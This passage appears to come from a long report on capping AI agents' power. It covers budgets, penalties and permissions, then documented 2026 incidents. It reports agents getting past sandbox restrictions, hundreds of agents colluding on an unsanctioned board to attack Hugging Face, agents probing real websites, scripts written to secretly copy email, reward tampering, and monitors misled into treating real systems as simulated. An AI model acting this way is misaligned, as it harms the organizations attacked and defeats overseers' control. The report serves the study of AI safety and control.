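They state that the best policy under this rule exceeds the limit by at most δ if λ is at least R/δ, where R is the largest possible reward. This holds if rewards lie between 0 and R. If rewards can be as low as −R, which the theorem also allows, λ has to be twice as large, because avoiding a violation could then lower the model's reward by up to 2R. With rewards between 0 and 10, for example, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 requires a λ of at least 100. In practice they use a moderate fixed weight, so the theorem gives only a loose bound on the excess for the models they trained. The limit also applies to the average rather than to each answer, since they considered a limit on every answer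 too brittle to train.

Pandit and colleagues also changed the measure of harm, training a classifier only on labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Safe RLHF's harm model learns partly from comparisons, so it has to rate one answer as more harmful than the other even when both are harmless. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the comparisons can push a safe answer's score into the unsafe range. In one case, the model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, while the classifier scored the same answer 0.05. A power measure that learned only from comparisons would be even less suitable for a budget, because it could rank two agents without showing whether either was above 4 units.

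Human judges preferred the resulting language model to existing baselines in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, including on prompts designed to get around its safety training. The researchers changed the harm measure and the penalty together, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

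## Language-model agents under token, money and tool-call budgets

Developers can run a trained language model as an agent for hours at a time. Each step uses tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes, and many steps include a tool call, such as a web search or a command to another program. Developers set budgets on tokens, money and tool calls mainly to control costs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, ran for eleven days and left their developers with a $47,000 bill. The experiments on such budgets measured spending and task success, not power. But because software can count tokens and calls exactly, the experiments show how agents behave under a limit when measurement is not the main difficulty.

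### How a running agent gets its budget

A developer can set an enforced cap, where the software running the agent counts what the agent uses and stops it at the limit. Alternatively, the developer can show the model its remaining budget and rely on it to economize, or apply a penalty during training by lowering the score for long answers.

Cutoffs are inexact because the software usually receives the token count for a model call only after the call has ended. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a cap of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The test software in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, also checks budgets only between calls. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, tested a gateway that relays an agent's calls to language models and receives the price of each call only afterwards.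 On average, the agent overspent by the price of the call that crossed the limit.

*Token Budgets* also tested a program that estimates the price of each call in advance and blocks any call that would exceed the budget. This works only if the estimate is never too low, and a simpler estimator set aside too little money when tools added text to the prompt. Checking in advance matters even more for power, because detecting administrator rights after the agent has obtained them is too late. McMahan and Zhu's method removes the action that would obtain them before the agent can choose it.

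Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, propose a token budget that works through a Lagrange multiplier λ, like the adjustable penalty on power described earlier. If the best policy leaves part of the budget unused, λ is zero and tokens carry no penalty. Otherwise λ equals the value of one more token. The framework's "Budget Controller" is supposed to keep λ near zero while plenty of tokens remain, so the model can reason at length, and to raise λ as token use approaches the budget, so the model reasons briefly and acts.

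This is only a design and does not show that the method works. The controller also does not quite follow the theory behind it. In theory, λ is constant throughout the task, so an agent that would otherwise run out of tokens should use fewer from the start. With the controller, the agent could reason freely at first and then have to rush the final steps.

### What a tighter cap costs

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Before any further training, its results at different cutoffs were:

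| Token limit | Attempts cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 9.2% |
| 16,000 | 67% | 34.2% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 65.4% |
| 64,000 | 7% | 78.8% |

At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, the two percentages in each row add up to about 100, so nearly every attempt that finished was correct. The cutoff lowered the score by stopping attempts before they finished, not by making the reasoning worse.

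Some of that unfinished work was still useful. When the researchers stopped the model at 4,000 tokens and made it give a short answer, its accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points on the mathematics problems, 14.5 on programming tasks and 56.2 on graduate-level science questions. The science questions are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing accounts for part of that 56.2-point gain.

Ye and Tan found a similar pattern with 50 logic puzzles. With a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, the model solved 70% of them and timed out on 26%. With 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning, it solved 86% and timed out on 10%.

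Agents that search the web were less sensitive to tool-call budgets in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They gave Gemini-2.5-Pro difficult research questions and two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages, with a separate cap on each:

| Calls allowed per tool | Balance shown | Correct answers | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
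|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 30 | no | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Without the balance, cutting the allowance from 100 calls to 10 lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. The agent had averaged just 14 searches with the larger allowance.

In Ye and Tan's programming experiment, one agent wrote code and another tested it. With a cap of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, the agents used 90% fewer tokens than with no token cap and up to six rounds. They solved 37 of 70 problems instead of 42. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. The capped agents also saw messages about their remaining budget, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the token cap, the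 limit on rounds and the messages.

A cap can do much more harm when an agent has to plan a large project. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2.6 and 5.6 million items to process, such as product listings, with a budget of 5 million tokens and ten hours. The budget was far too small to put every item through the model, so the agents had to build something that used fewer resources, such as a program or a small specialized model. The software stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered its answers.

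The researchers repeated the 21 runs with the limit stated but not enforced. On a task of detecting AI-written text, where chance scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929. GPT 5.6 Sol's score for extracting product details rose from 0.184 to 0.386. But the number of runs that did clearly worse than the same model answering items one at a time fell only from 48 to 47 out of 60. The cutoff had badly lowered the scores of a few runs, but most of the shortfall had other causes.

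### Showing the agent its balance

The search agent answered fewer questions correctly when its cap was cut from 100 calls per tool to 10, but showing it how many calls it had left made up the loss. With that count visible, it answered 12.8% of questions correctly, about as many as with 100 calls and no count. Part of the gain came from using more of its allowance, since it opened almost twice as many pages as it did under the same cap without the count.

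With 100 calls per tool, giving agents the balance raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The agents also received advice on how to search at different budget levels, so the balance alone may not explain the improvement.

Liu and colleagues got a larger gain from a system that plans around its remaining budget and checks its own answers. It scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check and 24.6% when it kept making new attempts until the budget ran out. Using the whole budget makes sense for web searches, but a designer would not want a system to do this with a power budget. A message such as the one shown to these agents, "Make the best use of the available resources", would encourage the system to use it all.

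Knowing its remaining balance also helps a model only if it can judge how much the rest of the task will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models on box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They recorded each model working without a budget limit, then replayed the run. At every step, the model had to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible.

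The models guessed too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and task. In failed runs, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Ending each run as soon as the model judged success impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training a smaller model on the puzzles raised its accuracy at judging whether it would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, however, its ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

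Such optimism can lead an agent into dead ends, such as taking a server offline without enough budget left to bring it back.

### Limits that the model is only told about

The agents in Sonthalia and colleagues' study knew that the software would stop them at 5 million tokens, and they could check their remaining balance at any time. They still hit the limit in 35% of runs. In one of these runs, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, started a script that sent thousands of items to the model, and ran out soon afterwards. The 35% figure is only a rough guide to how often agents would exceed an unenforced limit, because the threat of being stopped may have made them more careful. For the runs without enforcement, the researchers report how the scores changed but not how many agents exceeded the limit.

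Requests for shorter reasoning have little effect on some models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to solve school mathematics problems within a set number of reasoning tokens. The model used 433 tokens on average when asked for 256, a 69% overrun, and 735 when allowed 1,024. Its accuracy was about the same at every budget. Zavidnyi and colleagues likewise found that models largely ignore a stated budget unless they were trained with one.

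Training can improve compliance. *L1* (2025) reports models that adjust the length of their reasoning to a number in the prompt, even on kinds of task they were not trained on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that a training penalty for straying too far from the stated length brought the model closer to its budget. The most effective version of the penalty allowed a deviation of 600 tokens at first and gradually reduced it to 100, so the model could learn the task before the budget became strict.

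### Cutoffs and penalties on hard tasks

A cutoff that applies only while the agent is in use affects only the tasks that need more than the limit. A penalty that the model learns during training can change how it works on every task. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that a cutoff during training can do this too.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens. A correct answer within the limit earned 1 point, and a wrong or unfinished answer earned nothing. Other versions added a penalty that grew from 0 to 1 over the last 512 tokens before the limit, ignored unfinished attempts, or made the model give a short answer when it reached the limit. The trained models then solved the following shares of the AIME problems at different limits:

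| Training | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Cutoff only | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Cutoff and length penalty | 44.2% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Unfinished attempts ignored | 38.3% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Forced answer at the limit | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |

Training with the cutoff raised the score by 41 points under an 8,000-token limit but lowered it by 22 points under a 64,000-token limit, because the model had learned to finish early. With the 64,000-token limit, models trained this way averaged about 6,200 tokens per answer, compared with 27,300 for the original. Prompting a version trained at 4,000 tokens to continue reasoning did not raise its mathematics score at 64,000. A developer can raise an enforced cap whenever a task needs more tokens, but raising the limit did not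 reverse the effect of training on these models.

The length penalty gave lower scores than the cutoff alone at every limit in the table. But each result has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the researchers trained the penalty version only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

How many points a model loses by learning to be brief depends on the task. On the graduate-level science questions, the model trained at 8,000 tokens used less than half as many tokens as the original and lost only 2.2 points at the 64,000 limit. On the programming tasks, it used about a fifth as many and lost 1.0 point. The original model often kept reasoning on those tasks for little benefit, whereas many of the competition problems needed long solutions.

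In principle, a penalty also lets an agent skip tasks that need too many tokens. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.03 per thousand tokens. An agent that knew how many tokens each task needed would do a 20,000-token task, where the penalty is 0.6, and immediately skip a 40,000-token task, where it is 1.2. With a 16,000-token cutoff and no penalty, the agent would have no reason to stop early, so it could use 16,000 tokens on each task and finish neither. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that current models often can't tell in advance which tasks to skip.

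If a penalty applies only to tokens beyond a budget, the agent may give up as it approaches the limit. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies this problem in training a controller that guides another model's reasoning. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 and the penalty for going over budget is 0.3, continuing past the limit is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 30%. The controller therefore abandons the hardest questions first. The paper's remedy is to penalize wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

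That remedy would be dangerous for a power budget, because it would penalize an agent for leaving power unused when it fails. Some length rewards have a similar problem. *BudgetThinker* (2025) bases its reward on how far the length is above or below the budget, as a fraction of the budget. If the same measure were applied to a budget of 4 units of power, an agent that used 1 unit would have the same deviation, 0.75, as one that used 7. A designer who wants to limit power should penalize only use above the budget.

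### Why a spending cap is not a power cap

A plan that gains a lot of power can use little of the agent's budget. In the website example, suppose the agent needs 40,000 tokens to read the code and make the modest repair, but only 5,000 to obtain administrator rights and carry out the sweeping plan. A cap of 10,000 tokens would rule out the safer plan and allow the more dangerous one.

Tokens mostly measure how much an agent reads and writes. Cao and colleagues' framework separates internal reasoning, which uses tokens without changing anything outside the agent, from actions that change the outside world. A short command that creates an administrator account may use fewer tokens than the reasoning that led to it. A model that uses few tokens can also still be capable. In *GateTruth*, Claude Opus was the only model to meet most of the objectives in one set of tasks, and it had the lowest typical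 token use of the three Anthropic models tested.

An agent can also use a small budget to build tools that keep working after the budget is gone. In Sonthalia and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 built tools that judged how well 2.6 million products matched shoppers' searches, at an average cost of $26.28 per run. Running the model on every item would have cost an estimated $17,273. The tools scored about 82% as high as the model itself, and tools of this kind almost never needed further calls to the model. This is only indirect evidence about power, since the tools did harmless work, but the budget did not limit how much work they could do afterwards.

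Access also differs from tokens in that an agent can share it without using it up. Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent gives its helpers total no more than its own, and their software enforced this in all 50 trials. An agent with 100,000 tokens, for example, could give two helpers 50,000 each. But if it gave both an administrator password, all three would have full access.

Money is closer to power than tokens or tool calls are, because an agent with money can buy many other things. But a spending limit does not limit what the agent earns, receives as gifts or persuades people to do for free. Under such a limit, $20 spent on a finished report also counts the same as $20 spent renting a server that the agent can keep using.

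A resource budget can still make a power cap more reliable by limiting how many plans the agent examines. In the earlier example with an imperfect power measure, comparing 100 variants of the sweeping plan instead of 1,000 cut the chance of a takeover under the power cap from 74% to 13%. If examining each variant uses 1,000 tokens, a budget of 100,000 tokens would limit the agent to 100 variants.

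## Permission and scope limits in deployed agents

Permissions are closer to a power cap than spending limits are, because they restrict what an agent can do rather than how much it uses. If the network does not grant the website agent administrator rights, the agent cannot carry out the sweeping plan, even if its objective strongly favors the plan or it badly misjudges the plan's power.

An enforced cap gives this guarantee only if every route to the forbidden power passes through the limit and the limit is configured as the designer intended. Denying rights to an agent's login does not stop it from controlling the network if it can also do so from a backup server that never checks permissions. If an administrator believes a permission is off when it is on, the agent can still use it.

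The actions that a limit permits must not combine to give an agent the power that the limit is meant to exclude. An agent that is allowed to create accounts and edit the rules for accounts effectively has administrator rights, although neither permission includes them. The same problem arises across agents, since ten agents capped at 4 units each could control 40 units if they can pool their access.

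These conditions apply to the mechanism that enforces the limits, so a designer can test them before the agent runs. They become harder to meet as agents improve, because a more capable agent can find ways around the limits, or combinations of permissions, that the designer missed.

### Options and motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which shapes what an AI agent can do, from motivation control, which shapes what it wants. An enforced cap is a form of option control, while penalties and constraints in the objective are forms of motivation control.

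Carlsmith analyses when an agent would rationally "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its designers did not intend. The agent compares its best rogue plan with its best alternative, and the result depends on the rogue plan's chance of success and on four attitudes: its satisfaction with the alternative, its ambition for the power it would gain, its inhibition about what it would have to do to get that power, and its aversion to failing. In one of his examples, an employee could steal $10 million from her company but would have to lie, might get caught and would spend her life on the run. She may decline because she likes her job, doesn't want the money that much, thinks stealing is wrong or fears prison.

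He gives no formula, but a simple one captures most of the comparison. If p is the chance of success, the agent goes rogue when

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Suppose ambition is 10, inhibition 3, failure aversion 4 and satisfaction 2. When p is 0.5, the left side is 1.5, so the agent keeps to its job. When p is 0.9, the left side is 5.9 and the agent goes rogue. The designer can prevent this with a better limit that lowers p below about 0.55, or with training that raises inhibition above about 7.3. Combining smaller changes to both would also work.

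A limit has to be much stronger when the agent has nothing to lose. If the agent's satisfaction and failure aversion are both zero, it goes rogue whenever it has any chance of success, so only a perfect limit deters it. An agent with an impossible task and no reward for stopping is in roughly this position.

Carlsmith thinks AI safety researchers have focused too much on the extremes of agents that would be safe whatever their options and limits that would keep an agent safe whatever its motives. He expects AI safety to need a mixture of the two, much as people prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

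### The nearest unblocked strategy

The main objection to enforced limits is that blocking a plan does not change the agent's reasons for wanting it. Suppose the firm blocks the website agent's route to administrator rights. The agent still maximizes utility, so it turns to the next best plan, which may gain the same control by a slightly different route. If this plan has a utility of 0.99, the one after it 0.98, and so on, each new rule lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 and leaves its power at 10 units. The designer would need 40 rules to bring the agent's best option down to the middle plan's 0.6. AI safety researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy.

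Some conclude that safety should be part of the objective. A penalty on power applies however the agent gains it, so the designer doesn't have to think of every variation in advance. With λ = 0.1, every variation loses a full point and scores zero or less, while the modest plan scores 0.4.

However, the penalty covers every variation only if the power measure does. In the earlier example with an imperfect measure, an agent comparing 100 variants usually found one whose power the measure understated. Under a penalty, that variant is the nearest unblocked strategy. Carlsmith raises the problem for an AI's motives, not for outside limits. He expects that an AI able to take over the world in many different ways would probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out.

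Instead of writing 40 rules, the designer can also list what the agent may do and refuse everything else. This covers variations nobody has thought of, provided the permitted actions are safe in combination. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that environments for testing hacking ability by default allow only one outside connection, to the model being tested.

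A general rule inside the agent can also limit what it does. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes separating an AI system's goals from its safety constraints. The constraints would be negative human rights, such as the rights to life and property, which protect people from interference. Before acting, the system would predict which of its plans might violate these rights and discard those plans. A court-like body would make the final decision on what counts as a violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that general principles are more likely to cover new situations than a collection of narrow rules. They do not offer a concrete technical method, and the protection would depend on the system's predictions, as with any constraint in the objective.

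The objection is still right that an agent may keep looking for a way past a limit, as several did in documented cases from 2026.

### Agents that got past their limits

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into the restrictions of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, they stopped and returned to the user, but the new model often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on called for public submissions. The model spent an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions, a step on which earlier models had given up, and then posted its results publicly.

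In another case, a check blocked the model, which then got past it through steps that each looked acceptable. Here permitted actions added up to a forbidden outcome, a failure that approving actions one at a time cannot prevent. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The post doesn't give the number of runs or failures, so it shows that this kind of failure happens but not how often.

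The largest incident also began at OpenAI in July, during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's agents gained unauthorized internet access. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used the board.

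Wijk and colleagues examined only agents that had used it, so their counts don't show how many of the others tried to get past a limit and failed, and how many never tried. They also warn that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The incident shows why a cap on each agent does not cap the group. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the others. A designer who had measured one isolated agent's power would have underestimated what 700 of them could do.

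Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. This fits Carlsmith's comparison, since an agent that can't succeed by permitted means and gains nothing by stopping has little reason to respect a limit. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the formula, this raises satisfaction with the alternative.

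Some agents that found the board called the activity unethical and left without taking part, so motives made a difference even after the limits had failed.

OpenAI had also not applied all of its usual safeguards to these tests. It later measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure in the same kind of test, and reports that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of its public product. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates or separate the effect of the software from that of the instructions. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but the monitoring did not cover these tests.

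### Limits that were missing or misconfigured

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. These runs made up three incidents and involved three organizations.

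Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, and the designers believed this was true, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models could therefore go online without bypassing any technical control.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate may understate how often an agent with a missing limit causes harm, because it covers every run that might have had internet access. If far fewer runs had access, the rate among those would be much higher.

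The count also depends on how thoroughly a company looks. Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident in a group of transcripts that the earlier search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests, training and other use, and found no other case as severe. Two of the affected organizations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, so a company that waits for complaints would miss such cases.

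In its August 31 post, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When it reviewed recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside the sandbox. It found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox itself to reach forbidden outside resources.

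The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides the clearest counts. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
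| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm but says that several cases came close to causing it, and that preventing it depended on people's vigilance.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them escaped from a sandbox. It had not told them to leave real people alone. AISI therefore neither enforced nor fully stated the scope of the exercise. The difference between 9 in 43 and 1 in 35 suggests that models differ in how far they keep to an implied scope, but the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused things that an earlier one had left behind. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the exercise look impossible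 to solve within its scope. AISI points out that this can't fully explain the behavior, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had what they needed.

Other companies have reported similar failures. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), Google and Meta, like Anthropic, traced their incidents to misconfigured tests. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations its models might have affected, but that figure is not a count of confirmed breaches.

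### Incidents in October and November 2026

More cases followed these disclosures, although most of the available accounts are second-hand. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes an experiment in which the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. On October 20, about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. During three hours of monitoring, Epoch AI recorded more than 200 attempts to reach its confidential test records.

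When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents returned to the real one, and when they were blocked again, they looked for other routes. This behaviour closely matches the nearest unblocked strategy, though the instruction never to stop made it more likely. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) covers a breach at WorkOS, a software company. WorkOS said on November 6 that an agent had retrieved customer records from one of its internal tools in October. The security researcher running the agent said it had left its test sandbox and was never supposed to contact WorkOS.

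Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a case that OpenAI disclosed on November 18, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. Because the scripts never ran, it is unknown whether a limit would have stopped them.

### What the counts leave out

Calculating how often a limit holds requires the number of attempts to get past it as well as the number that succeeded. Five breaches in 10 attempts mean the limit held half the time, while five in 10,000 mean it held 99.95% of the time. Incident reports describe breaches but rarely count failed attempts. A long period without breaches may mean that the limit is strong or that no agent has tested it.

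The cases are also weak evidence of how common such behaviour is across all use. Most come from hacking tests in which the developers had switched off some safeguards and instructed the agents to break into something. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Even a much lower rate could produce many incidents, because ordinary use involves far more runs than testing.

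### Training agents to stay within scope

If limits sometimes fail, it matters whether training can make an agent respect them anyway. The available evidence concerns general training in good behaviour. None of the models in these reports is known to have been trained with a penalty on measured power, so neither their failures nor their successes show whether such a penalty would work.

Anthropic recreated its most worrying incident in simulation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Training had apparently improved, but a 30% failure rate would be far too high for a limit on dangerous power. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do so in a real one.

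Newer models do not always stay within scope more reliably than older ones. OpenAI's long-running model tried to get past restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped when they reached them. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. When it trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. By July 20, several weeks after it began restoring access, the company had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. But it had also added a new monitor, so training alone may not explain the lack of serious circumvention.

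After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began developing training environments that teach models to keep to their original task and permissions, even when they come across exposed credentials or persuasive messages from other agents. The company gives no results for this training.

Motives are also harder to check than permissions. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had mostly treated the real systems as part of a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

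An internal research model ended its attack once it realized that the target was real, which seemed to show the right motives. But when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7's behavior was more encouraging because, although it attacked a company it knew to be real, it did so significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

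Biased reasoning would be a serious problem for a power penalty that relies on the agent's own estimates. An agent that interprets evidence in favour of its task would tend to underestimate a plan's power when that power is most useful, making the penalty too small.

Training can also weaken restraint. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic reports that, in simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and that it would tamper with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training. A designer who trains an agent with a power penalty would have to watch for the same effect, since the agent could cheat by exploiting a flaw in the power measure.

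Developers hope that several imperfect safeguards will work together. If a sandbox fails in 1% of dangerous runs and a monitor misses 1%, both fail in only one dangerous run in 10,000, provided the failures are independent, which they may not be. Anthropic found in tests that monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour.

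### What permissions and sandboxes cost

Tighter limits take time and money, but the developers' own accounts give only a rough idea of how much. OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face incident has required substantial engineering effort, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the new safeguards. Anthropic paused outside tests of hacking ability and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Some of those environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as part of a broader security effort that began in April, before it discovered the incidents.

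These figures describe what it took to rebuild limits across a company. They don't show how much less work an agent finishes under a given permission, which a designer would need to know to compare a cap with a penalty. OpenAI comes closest, saying that the first version of its monitor was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced "unnecessary interruptions". It does not say how many interruptions there were or how many tasks they delayed.

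Interruptions can take a lot of staff time because serious incidents are rare. Suppose that one run in 23,500 is dangerous, as in Anthropic's first count, and that a monitor catches every dangerous run but also stops 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 235 false alarms for each real one. OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If each false alarm took 30 minutes to check, people would spend about 118 hours on false alarms for every incident they prevented.

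Withholding a permission altogether requires no such checks, but it stops every task that needs the permission. AISI had given its agents internet access to make the tests realistic and to let the agents fetch the tools they needed. It now requires a reason for internet access each time and is building finer controls so that an agent can reach only what its task requires.
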